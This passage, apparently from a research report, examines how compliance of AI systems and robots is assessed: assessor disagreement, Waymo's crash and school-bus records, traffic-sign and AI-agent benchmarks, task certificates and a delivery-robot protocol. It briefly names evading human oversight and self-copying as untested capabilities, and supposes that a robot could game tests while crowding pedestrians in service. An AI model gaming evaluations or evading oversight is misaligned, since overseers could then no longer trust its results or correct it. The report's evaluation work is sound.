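All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The documents are also artificial, written by a model from a prompt that specified which breach to include. Breaches planted this way may be easier to find than those in a real manufacturer's file.

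### When assessors may disagree

Disagreements about facts usually have a right answer, which assessors can often find in the file. In one assurance case that Yu and colleagues used, for an infusion pump, two different claims were labelled G3, and only one had evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that both lacked it. The models also objected to claims whose supporting documents they had never received. Those objections are harder to blame on the reviewer, and the remedy is to give every assessor the same file.

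Disagreements about the law can be legitimate, even when a benchmark has an answer key. Virgolin and colleagues asked assistants whether a system that only removes duplicate records for a high-risk use is itself high-risk. The correct answer in the key was a clear no, and the judge model marked the assistants wrong in 45 of 48 gradings, mostly because they had answered with something like "not necessarily". That answer is defensible, because the Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks does not apply to systems that profile people. The researchers concede that such failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

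They also asked whether an industrial robot's AI module, which slows the robot down near workers, needed its own assessment under the AI Act and whether the maker had to enter it in the EU database. Fifteen of 16 answers missed at least one reference in the answer key. The assistant with the best overall score cited Article 49, on registration, instead of Article 71, on the database. Article 49 seems a reasonable citation for a question about registering. The key also uses the law as of 1 May 2026, before the Digital Omnibus changed the rules for machinery, so an assistant that applied the amended law could have lost marks for it. If assessors record the date of the legal text they used, they can tell when their answers differ because they applied different versions of the law rather than because they disagree.

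The remaining disagreements are about whether the evidence is sufficient. In one excerpt from Marino and colleagues, a fictional traffic-safety system had learned mostly from wealthy city centres. The outlying districts had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the maker had responded with partial corrections and a warning to users. All three legal experts noticed the gap and considered the response inadequate, but one gave a 2 and the others a 3. The expert who gave the 2 explained that Article 10, on data, has few clear limits, so the minimum for compliance was uncertain. Rereading the excerpt would not settle this, because the law does not specify how large a gap a warning can excuse.

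A disagreement between two assessors is legitimate if both have read the file correctly and applied the law in force, and both can say what further evidence would change their minds. A verdict that changes because a user complained, or because a provider replaced the model behind the chatbot doing the assessment, does not meet this test.

Averages and medians tend to hide legitimate disagreements. One excerpt on risk management in AIReg-Bench received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a language model that gave it a 5 would count as exactly right, although one legal expert thought compliance very unlikely. For a real robot, that split would be a good reason to ask for more evidence before approving it. Discussion can hide the same information if the assessors report only their consensus. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues avoided this by not reconciling their experts' scores, and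 a certification body could avoid it by recording each assessor's verdict and reasons before the panel meets.

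## Records of rule-breaking and crashes on the road

Tests and documents can only predict how a vehicle will behave in service. Driverless taxis now have a long record of how they have behaved, but regulators, companies, police and bystanders each hold a different part of it. Some count crashes and others count traffic offences, and only one company publishes the full mileage needed to turn those counts into rates.

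### Who records what

The main American source is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required makers and operators to report crashes that happen while the automation is engaged or within 30 seconds afterwards. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe the current version, in force since 16 June 2025. A company has five days to report a driverless car's crash if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leads to a vehicle being towed. Other crashes that cause property damage must be reported the following month, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something.

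The previous version covered every crash, however minor. A company whose vehicles crashed equally often in 2024 and 2026 would therefore file fewer reports in 2026, and the raw counts would falsely suggest an improvement.

NHTSA collects these reports to find defects, and in 2026 it asked to continue collecting them for another three years. The order is less suited to judging compliance, partly because companies do not have to report how far they drive, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body funded by American insurers.) The order also covers only crashes, so companies do not have to report a car that runs a red light and hits nothing.

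Police can fill part of that gap. Since July 2026, a 2024 California law, Assembly Bill 1777, has allowed officers to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the state's motor vehicle department. The number of notices will still depend on how many officers are watching and how willing they are to do the paperwork.

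Other people's cameras record some incidents that police miss. Many American school buses have cameras that film vehicles passing the extended stop arm, and passers-by film with their phones. Nobody has to publish this footage, and it covers only places where somebody had a camera.

Companies choose which figures they publish. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, along with its crashes and comparisons with human drivers. Researchers can download the underlying counts and match them to the federal reports. Waymo does not include a similar count of traffic offences.

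### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus that had its lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo told the regulator it had installed a software fix on all affected vehicles by 17 November. On 10 December it filed a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the defect could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then pass it.

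Incidents continued after the fix. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that the total number of incidents is hidden and that a query is not a finding.

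The school districts' counts and Waymo's statement about citations below come from St-Pierre (2026), *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. The report of no collisions comes from The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

| Who reported it | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Austin schools | Violations | 19 |
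| Atlanta schools | Violations | 6 |
| Waymo | School-bus citations since March 2026 | 0 |
| Waymo's recall filing | Collisions | 0 |
| NHTSA | Incidents identified in its investigation | Total hidden, "a majority" after the fix |

These figures count different things, so they don't contradict one another. A citation requires somebody to notice the offence and decide to issue one. Zero citations since March could mean that the cars stopped for every school bus, or that nobody cited them when they failed to stop. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

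None of the figures has a useful denominator. Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta by June 2026, which would give 0.9 and 0.7 violations per million miles. But the violations and the miles may not cover the same months, and miles driven at midnight or in July involve no school buses. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California.

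The right denominator would be the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped bus with its lights flashing. Probably only Waymo could count these encounters, using its sensor logs.

Without that number, NHTSA's "majority" doesn't show whether the fix helped. Suppose counting began with the school year in August 2025, and there were 40 incidents in the roughly 60 school days before the fix and 60 in the roughly 170 after it. Incidents per school day would have fallen by nearly half, and incidents per mile would have fallen further if the fleet was growing. Schools may also have watched more closely after the first reports, which would raise the later count.

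It is easier to judge whether the cars complied. They must stop for each bus, so one confirmed failure to stop is a breach even if the fix prevented a hundred others.

### What counts as a crash

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers requires a common definition of a crash, because the two groups' crashes are recorded very differently. Data on human drivers' crashes comes mostly from police reports, and people often don't call the police about a scraped bumper. Companies operating driverless cars had to report even such minor damage until June 2025.

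In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by reading the companies' descriptions of the incidents. The three IIHS researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents off public roads, incidents under manual driving and events that were not really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the vehicle. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

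Those cars had driven 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles. The middle row below is the published result, and the other rows are calculated from the study's counts.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every driverless crash in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
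| Police-reportable, yes or maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Police-reportable, yes only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because it compares all of Waymo's crashes, including slight contacts, with only the human crashes reported to police. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a study of human ride-hail drivers that included minor crashes and estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million miles. The estimate rests on some debatable assumptions, but it would have to be nearly nine times too high for human drivers to match Waymo's rate of 7.4.

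The middle row depends on judgement, so Teoh and colleagues checked it against signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". It is reassuring that the shares rise in that order. Their suggestion that the figures show the method was conservative is less convincing, because the percentages work out to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they judged reportable.

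Police involvement does not always lead to a report, but the main result would hold even if it did. Counting 16% of the excluded driverless Waymo crashes would add about 49 crashes, and the rate would still be 44% below the human rate.

A weakness of the method is that the operators write the descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to a larger set of federal reports. Among crashes whose data fields named a police agency, the model labelled 46% as not reportable because the description never mentioned the police. It did the same for 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by counting every such crash as reportable.

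Whether a vehicle was towed is no better as a measure of severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which only the other party did, although the automated vehicle was usually the stationary one. Operators often tow an automated vehicle because it can't resume driving itself, which can happen when a sensor breaks.

### Which roads, and how many unreported crashes

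Waymo's own comparison reaches almost the same conclusion on injuries as the IIHS study, from very different rates.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Roads for human drivers | Whole urban areas, without motorways | Local counties, without motorways, weighted towards areas where Waymo drives most |
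| Correction for unreported human injury crashes | None | Assumes 32% go unreported |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and humans | 0.28 and 1.49 | 0.67 and 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% lower | 82% lower |
| The same rates in San Francisco | 0.31 and 1.27 | 0.67 and 6.71 |

Both of Waymo's rates are more than twice those in the IIHS study. Much of the gap probably comes from minor injuries in Waymo's count. Waymo includes any alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues left out crashes such as those in which a person complained of pain and then walked away.

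Each comparison is internally consistent, but mixing their figures gives very misleading results. Comparing Waymo's figure of 0.67 with the IIHS figure for humans gives a reduction of only 55%, while comparing the IIHS figure for Waymo with Waymo's human benchmark gives 93%.

The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the difference in the human rates. If a share *u* of crashes goes unreported, then

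$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}}{1-u}$$

Setting *u* = 0.32 raises the human rate by 47%. Without this correction for under-reporting, Waymo's benchmark would be about 2.56 and its reduction 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that under-reporting may differ between cities.

In San Francisco, the two human benchmarks differ by a factor of more than five. The correction accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and much of the rest probably comes from the choice of roads. The IIHS study covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Waymo's benchmark comes closer to measuring how a human would have done on the same trips, but it also favours Waymo and relies on a model of how risk varies across the city.

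Empty cars complicate the injury figures in both comparisons. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who can be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Jang estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often crashes cause injury. Fewer injuries benefit the public, but injuries avoided because a car was empty are not evidence that it was driven carefully.

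The IIHS study's funding and judgements are independent of Waymo, but its mileage figures and crash descriptions come from the company.

### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have tried to agree on how to make such comparisons. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out recommendations for retrospective automated vehicle evaluation (RAVE). Four of the 15 authors worked for Waymo and two for its competitor Cruise, while others came from universities, insurers and IIHS. Waymo says the checklist is on its way to becoming an international standard.

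Under the checklist, researchers should use the same kind of crash and the same measure of exposure for the system and its benchmark, and account for geography, road type and operating conditions. They should also use crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because the second can mislead. If one system drives 1,000,000 miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against 250,000, both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash. But the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark, and the second has 50% fewer.

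Readers can use the list to check how a study handled each problem, but it allows different solutions. Teoh and Kidd helped write it, as did several Waymo researchers, yet the two groups chose human benchmarks for San Francisco that differ fivefold.

### Two events in 10 million miles

Serious crashes are rare, so chance can dominate the record of a small fleet. Suppose a company drives 10 million miles and has two serious crashes, a rate of 0.2 per million. The usual exact method, which Waymo also uses, treats the count *X* as a Poisson variable and finds the lowest and highest expected counts that fit the result reasonably well:

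$$P(X\ge 2\mid \lambda_{\text{low}})=0.025,\qquad P(X\le 2\mid \lambda_{\text{high}})=0.025$$

The solutions are 0.24 and 7.22 crashes. Dividing them by 10 million miles gives a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.7 crashes per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark for serious injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles, so this company's crash rate could be almost nine times lower than that of human drivers or more than three times higher.

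In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but it came from two crashes in 555,000 miles. The interval runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, which is too wide to show whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower than the human rate.

A record with no deaths can be equally uninformative. In the IIHS data, human drivers had about 0.022 fatal crash involvements per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced 1.1 such involvements on average, and none about a third of the time.

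Small counts are less of a problem when the difference is very large. Waymo's later figures work out to about three serious injury crashes, compared with 58 expected from its benchmark. That is a reduction of between 85% and 99%, allowing for chance variation in the small count but not for errors in the benchmark.

The calculation also treats all the miles as if one system had driven them. Waymo has changed its software many times, and a new release starts with no miles. Even with no serious injury crashes, it would need about 14 million miles to show at the usual 95% confidence level that its rate was below 0.21 per million miles. A regulator who has to decide on the release sooner needs other evidence.

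### Which duties a crash record can test

Crash rates are most directly relevant to a duty to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. But the human rates in both comparisons include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

A stricter benchmark than the average driver could change the result in some places. If careful drivers crashed half as often as average ones, Waymo's overall crash rate in the IIHS study would still be 37% lower than theirs. But in San Francisco, where Waymo had 1.56 crashes per million miles against 2.40 for all drivers, its rate would be 30% higher than that of careful drivers. With only 25 crashes, that difference could be due to chance.

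Crashes are much weaker evidence about particular traffic rules, because a car can crash without breaking any. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, and in 28 it had been standing still. These judgements rest on the operators' descriptions, which may be slanted. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but when Jang had a language model read such descriptions, it identified only 7 of them. Human readers may do better, but they start from the same text.

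A car can also break a rule without crashing, as the school-bus case shows. The 19 violations in Austin would not raise a crash rate, and few parents would accept a low crash rate as an excuse for them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats studies that account for mileage as stronger comparative evidence than incident reports. That is right for comparing safety, but one clear video is better evidence of whether a car met its duty to stop for a school bus than crash statistics covering 271 million miles.

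Duties to document and report need a different kind of check. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged the person along the road. Cruise later accepted a consent order from NHTSA because it had not fully reported the crash. To establish that breach, the regulator had to compare Cruise's report with what had happened, and its crash rate was irrelevant.

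## Benchmarks, certificates and protocols that would make results comparable

Regulators usually have to approve a vehicle before it has a crash record, which takes years to build up. Tests done before approval give comparable verdicts only if assessors use the same criterion, measure, pass mark and conditions. A benchmark for traffic signs already fixes most of these, and a planned standard would cover AI agents in general. The company Wybe Labs has proposed certificates for single tasks, such as moving a patient into a wheelchair. None of these covers every step from a legal duty to a verdict, but a town could combine parts of them into a protocol for its delivery robots.

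### Thirty-four traffic signs

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) has automatic checkers, based on Russian traffic law, for 34 traffic signs, and places the signs on simulated roads taken from maps of Moscow. It excludes warning signs and others that impose no definite duty, and sorts the rest into 29 types of scenario: six about priority, four about speed, eight about obstacles and eleven about permitted routes.

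Each scenario gives the planner (the software that chooses the car's path) a reason to break the rule. In the no-entry scenario, the shortest route to the destination leads past the sign, but a longer legal route is available. In the give-way scenario, a convoy on the main road sets off just as the car arrives. If the main road were empty, a planner that ignored the sign would pass the test.

The main score is the share of runs in which the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Eight standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. After training on examples of legal driving, one of them improved from 5.9% to 72.3%.

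The low scores are weak evidence against the standard planners, which received no information about the signs. A planner that cannot detect a no-entry sign will naturally take the shortest route, and six of the eight scored zero on routes. But conventional measures would have hidden the problem. The planner CaRL reached its destination in 73.7% of runs and the retrained planner in 74.8%, although their main scores were 2.9% and 72.3%.

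The main score combines legal compliance with driving skill. The retrained planner obeyed the sign in 96.6% of its 5,800 test runs, but in about a quarter of all runs it obeyed the sign and then failed to arrive. Smirnova and colleagues combine the two because a car that crashes before it reaches the sign hasn't shown that it would obey, and a parked car would never break a rule. It would be clearer to count separately the runs in which the car obeyed, those in which it disobeyed, and those in which it never got far enough to do either.

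To check that the retrained planner was responding to the signs, the team hid the signs' identity in 580 test scenes. The main score fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, which is convincing evidence that it was. With the signs visible, however, the planner's compliance rate was 90.3% in these scenes and 96.6% on the full test, even though automatic checkers were used. A representative tenth of the full test should contain about 20 violations, but 90.3% implies 56. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and the team does not comment on it. The two calculations may treat unfinished runs differently.

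For planners tested in this simulator, the benchmark removes most of the variation that comes from the criterion, the measure, the conditions and the assessor's judgement. It removes less of the variation that comes from differences in law. On average, 92% of the signs have an equivalent in Germany, France, Italy and Turkey, but that doesn't establish that courts there would find violations in the same cases as the checker. The planners also receive each sign's meaning directly, so the benchmark doesn't test the effects of dirty signs or bad cameras, and it seldom makes two rules apply at once.

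### Questions that miss the law

The benchmark covers only duties that come from traffic signs, so a planner with a perfect score could still drive past a stopped school bus. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured a similar gap in benchmarks for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. They used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for such models.

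Three capabilities had no questions: evading human oversight, copying or improving oneself, and automating AI research. Controlling physical systems, the category closest to robotics, had 277 questions, but 245 of them came from a benchmark on social bias and only the other 32 came from elsewhere. Questions about stereotypes don't seem to test the ability to control a robot, so the language model probably misclassified most of the 245.

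Even a category with many questions can be misleading. The code lists the ability to process several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. Most of the 9,502 questions that seemed to test this ability only described something visual in words, such as a geometry question that explains its diagram. A developer could therefore report thousands of questions on this capability without showing the model a picture.

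The counts give a probing question and a trivial one equal weight, and the team excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks, some of which might have been relevant to AI research. Prandi and colleagues also acknowledge that companies run unpublished specialised tests. The main point probably still holds, because nobody designed these six benchmarks to test compliance with the code, and a high score on them is poor evidence of it.

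An assessor can apply the same method to robots by listing everyone a by-law protects and counting the tests for each group. If a delivery robot's test encounters all involve adults on foot, the count for children and wheelchair users is zero, however many encounters there are.

### A standard for AI agents

IEEE's *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents* (P3777) is meant to set core measures, evaluation procedures and reporting requirements. IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes standards, approved the project on 10 December 2025. In 2026 the project was still active, and the standard had not been published.

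The reporting requirements could be the most useful part, because they would apply even to agents that need different tests. The stated preference is for "objective, binary evaluation measures wherever possible". These leave assessors less to argue about, but a robot that passes a pedestrian at 0.49 m and one that passes at 0.10 m would both get a "no". A reader who thinks the limit should be 0.45 m could not recalculate the result unless the report also gave the distances.

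The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has drafted a benchmark recommendation that competes with P3777 (ITU, *Assessment criteria for artificial intelligence agents*, 2026). If the two documents define success differently, makers could choose the one that suits them. Still, a new benchmark is needed, because current benchmarks for AI agents are not designed to inform decisions about real-world deployment, according to MLCommons (2026), a consortium of companies and academic researchers.

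### Certificates for one task at a time

P3777 is general, whereas the scheme by Eide and Holt is very specific. Under ARC, approval has three stages:

1. A benchmark tests whether the AI model inside the robot respects physical safety limits.
2. An independent body tests the whole robot on eight capabilities, such as planning, correcting its own errors and recognising when it should not act.
3. The operator of a site authorises one robot to do one kind of task there.

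In an invented example, a meal-delivery robot in a care home averages 857 points out of 1,000 but scores 720 for handling unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750. The robot is therefore allowed to work only under supervision. Because a good average cannot make up for a score below the minimum, assessors would not be able to hide a failure by changing the weights used in the average.

To be given more autonomy, the robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. That allows one intervention in 400 hours, which is too few to measure a rate. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs help twice as often as the limit allows would still have a 41% chance of passing. Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as proposals that nobody has validated.

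Eide and Holt (2026), in *CRAB-H*, apply the same idea to healthcare tasks. Their example is moving a patient between a bed and a wheelchair. The profile for this task covers patients of 40 to 120 kg on a floor that is not slippery, and it contains definite pass marks:

| Requirement | Pass mark | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit unexpected forces | Stop above 50 N and respond within 200 ms | 20 transfers |
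| Detect a fall | Start supporting a patient more than 8° off balance within 150 ms, with no misses | 15 simulated events |
| Notice distress | Pause within 500 ms, at least 95% detected | 30 test situations |
| Position the patient | Within 50 mm and 5° | 20 transfers |
| Obtain consent | Ask before starting and at each new phase | 25 interactions |

Two assessors with this table would disagree much less than two who had to judge whether a transfer was "safe". But the samples are small. A robot that misses one fall in ten would pass 15 events without a miss about 21% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 events without a miss. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their numbers are suitable for a pilot but don't guarantee performance.

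Eide and Holt also require agreement between assessors. For safety-critical items, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for kappa or a similar statistic must be at least 0.80. This is a sensible precaution, but it can class a reliable assessment as unreliable when the robot performs well. Suppose one assessor decides that the robot noticed all 30 cases of distress and another decides that it noticed 29. They agree on 97% of cases, but kappa is exactly 0, so the assessment would fail. Eide and Holt know about this problem and ask for raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha to be reported as well, but alpha behaves much the same way here, and the threshold still applies.

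If assessors can't agree on an item, the scheme moves it from the certificate to the rules for the site. For example, a member of staff would have to watch over the patient's dignity during every transfer. That is better than certifying something nobody can judge consistently. But a maker could avoid certification on an awkward item if vague instructions led assessors to disagree. The example's kappa of 0.58 is not evidence about how well assessors judge dignity, because CRAB-H introduces it as a supposition and later describes it as a pilot result.

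### After the robot changes

A certificate describes the robot that the assessor tested. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes continuous monitoring to detect when the robot or its surroundings have moved outside the certified range. If the robot's behaviour changes, the operator restricts what it may do and orders a new assessment. If a care home changes its layout or starts admitting different patients, the certificate no longer applies, even if the robot has not changed. Any confirmed failure becomes a compulsory test case in the next assessment. This would make it much easier to compare assessments before and after an update.

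The central calculation is not ready for use. It expresses change as the distance between the robot's present state *S*(*t*) and the nearest point *b* in the certified range *B*:

$$\Delta(t)=\inf_{b\in B}\lVert S(t)-b\rVert$$

Suppose the certificate allows speeds up to 0.8 m/s and contact forces up to 50 N, and the robot now reaches 0.9 m/s and 70 N. The distance is √(0.1² + 20²), or about 20, and the extra speed has almost no effect on it. If speed is measured in millimetres per second instead, the distance is √(100² + 20²), or about 102, and speed accounts for most of it. The result therefore depends on the choice of units, which has nothing to do with safety. Eide and Holt concede that they have not fully specified the distance, and in practice they would monitor several indicators separately.

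None of the three papers tested a robot. The only measurements in ARC come from Google DeepMind, whose researchers found in 2025 that every leading AI model they examined broke physical safety limits in at least 30% of a demanding set of cases. Newer models may do better. Eide and Holt work for Wybe Labs, which develops governance tools commercially and would benefit if regulators adopted the scheme. They disclose this interest, and it doesn't make the task profiles a bad idea, but someone outside the company should test them.

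If it worked as intended, the scheme would remove variation in the criterion, the pass mark and the version of the robot. But an authorisation for one robot, task and site provides little evidence about the same robot in a neighbouring care home.

### A protocol for a delivery robot

An assessment protocol for the by-law that requires delivery robots to keep "a safe distance" could borrow the definite pass marks of CRAB-H and the targeted scenarios of TrafficSignBench. A usable version might contain these ten items:

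1. The legal provision and its version: section 4 of the by-law, as in force on 1 March 2026. After an amendment, readers can see which results are out of date.
2. The criterion: a moving robot stays at least the minimum distance from every pedestrian. If somebody walks up to it, it has to stop, and touching a stationary robot is not a breach. This settles the case of the child who pats it.
3. The measure: the smallest horizontal gap between the robot's shell and the pedestrian's body in each encounter, while the robot is moving.
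4. The pass mark and its reason: 0.5 m at speeds up to 1 m/s, which is roughly the distance the robot needs to stop.
5. The operating conditions: a dry, level pavement at least 2 m wide, in daylight, with a full load. The verdict does not cover ice or darkness.
6. The scenario sample: 300 encounters, divided equally between people who walk towards the robot, overtake it and cross its path. Volunteers play the adults and moving dummies the children. The assessor fixes the number in advance and takes half the scenarios from a published list and half from a sealed one.
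7. The system version: software, sensors, tyres and load, with a list of changes that require a new test.
8. The assessor's independence: who paid, who chose the scenarios, and whether the assessor helped to build the robot. Makers may use the protocol themselves if the report makes this clear.
9. The uncertainty: a tracking system outside the robot measures the gap with a standard uncertainty of 1 cm, and the assessor accepts only readings of at least 0.52 m.
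10. The raw data: the positions of the robot and the pedestrians 20 times per second, plus every restart, excluded run and human intervention.

*WP1 STATE OF THE ART* (Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues) lists standards for automated driving that could supply headings for items 5 and 6, including ISO 34503 on operating conditions and ISO 34504 on scenario attributes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording starting positions, retries and human help. It also recommends deciding beforehand when to stop testing. Otherwise, a tester could keep adding runs until the result looked good.

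The reason for the pass mark comes from a short calculation. If the robot travels at speed *v*, reacts after *t* seconds, brakes at *b* and keeps a margin *m*, it needs

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2b}+m$$

At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s, braking at 2 m/s² and a margin of 5 cm, *d* is 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.50 m. At 1.5 m/s it is about 0.91 m, so a faster robot needs a larger limit. Showing the calculation lets critics raise useful objections that they couldn't make to a bare "0.5 m", such as that a robot passing alongside somebody isn't driving at them, or that 0.2 s is optimistic. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) takes the same approach to the AI Act, turning its open wording into 43 criteria that software can check and publishing every threshold so that others can dispute it.

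The sample size also needs a justification. If the robot completes 300 independent encounters without a breach, the town can be 95% confident that its breach rate is below 1%. But a robot that meets 1,000 people a day could still crowd nearly ten of them. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 encounters without a breach, and the town has to decide whether the extra safety is worth the extra testing.

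Raw data can conflict with privacy, especially in healthcare. For wheelchair transfers, Eide and Holt would allow video only during the transfer, for at most 90 seconds, and would not allow it to be stored unless the patient consents again. On a pavement, publishing positions without video can avoid most of this problem, and the positions are still enough to recalculate every distance and check it against a different limit.

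Each duty should have its own score, just as Hajieghrary and colleagues separate imitation of a human driver from legal and safe driving. A robot might keep its distance in all 300 encounters and stop in all 20 tests of its emergency button, but leave enough room for a wheelchair on only 43 of 50 narrow pavements. The average of the three rates is 95%, which hides the fact that the robot blocks wheelchair users on about one narrow pavement in seven.

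### Shared cases and a trial between laboratories

Two assessors can follow the same ten items and still apply them differently. Anchor cases, a small set that every assessor judges along with the robot under test, would expose these differences. For the delivery robot, they could be twelve recorded encounters: four clear passes, four clear breaches and four difficult ones, such as a pedestrian who stumbles towards the robot. Because breaches are common in this set, kappa would be informative about how consistently the assessors judge, even if the new robot never broke the rule.

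Anchor cases can also correct differences in measurement. Suppose laboratory A tests robot 1, laboratory B tests robot 2, and both test the same reference cart, which runs on rails past a dummy. If *y* is a laboratory's result for its robot and *a* its result for the cart, the corrected difference between the robots is

$$(y_1-y_2)-(a_1-a_2)$$

Laboratory A measures 0.62 m for robot 1 and 0.55 m for the cart. Laboratory B measures 0.58 m for robot 2 and 0.49 m for the cart. Robot 1 seems to keep 4 cm further away, but laboratory A also measures 6 cm more for the cart. After correcting for this, robot 2 seems to keep 2 cm further away. If each measurement has an independent random error of 1 cm, the corrected difference has a random error of about 2 cm, so the laboratories can't tell which robot keeps further away. Repeated runs would reduce this error. The correction also assumes that each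 laboratory mismeasures the cart and the robot by the same amount, which might not hold if its tracker had trouble with a shiny shell.

A reference cart can be inexpensive. Winfield and Studley note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses wooden test pieces for mobile robots, which are much easier for others to reproduce.

Before adopting the protocol, the town should run a round robin. Six laboratories could test the same two robots, one of which the organisers have altered to pass people at 0.4 m. If the laboratories measure different distances, the measuring instructions need revising. If they measure the same distances but reach different verdicts, the criterion or the decision rule needs revising. The organisers should decide beforehand how much disagreement would stop them from adopting the protocol, because a group that has spent two years writing one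 will be tempted to accept too much.

The closest large example in robotics is probably RoboArena, described in *Physical AI*. Seven institutions with the same type of robot compared seven control programs in more than 600 runs. They ran the programs in pairs, without the evaluators knowing which was which, and combined the evaluators' preferences into a ranking. Pairing removes much of the difference between sites, because both programs are tested with the same table, lighting and evaluator. But a ranking has no pass mark, so even the top program could be unsafe.

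### Objections to a common test

Developers will train for any test that matters. Prandi and colleagues point out that OpenAI used data from two mathematics benchmarks to train GPT-4, which makes it harder to tell learning a skill from learning the test. The retrained planner in TrafficSignBench also trained on the same 29 types of scenario used in the test, although on different maps. Its result of 72.3% may therefore overstate how well it would do in a new kind of situation.

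Training for the test is harmless if the test covers the duty, since everyone wants cars to be trained to stop for pedestrians. It becomes a problem when the test leaves part of the duty out. A sealed set of scenarios helps, but developers will learn its contents over time, so the organisers have to replace some scenarios each year. They can keep the anchor cases unchanged to check that the new set is about as hard as the old one. Monitoring robots in service also helps, since a robot that passes every test but crowds people on real pavements has probably learned only how to pass the tests.

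A more serious risk is that everyone will adopt the same wrong criterion. If a protocol prescribed the average distance, every laboratory would overlook the same close passes. Without the protocol, at least one laboratory might have used the smallest distance. Publishing reasons and raw data reduces this risk because outsiders can recalculate the results. A compulsory review date would also help, but some risk remains because a town that has issued a hundred permits under one criterion will be reluctant to admit that it was wrong.

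Different machines may also need different tests. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) applied one positioning test three times each to an industrial arm and a humanoid. The arm's average error was 0.017 mm and hardly changed between trials, so three were plenty. The humanoid's results varied substantially, so it would need more trials. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups think delivery robots may need to be considered as a separate vehicle category.

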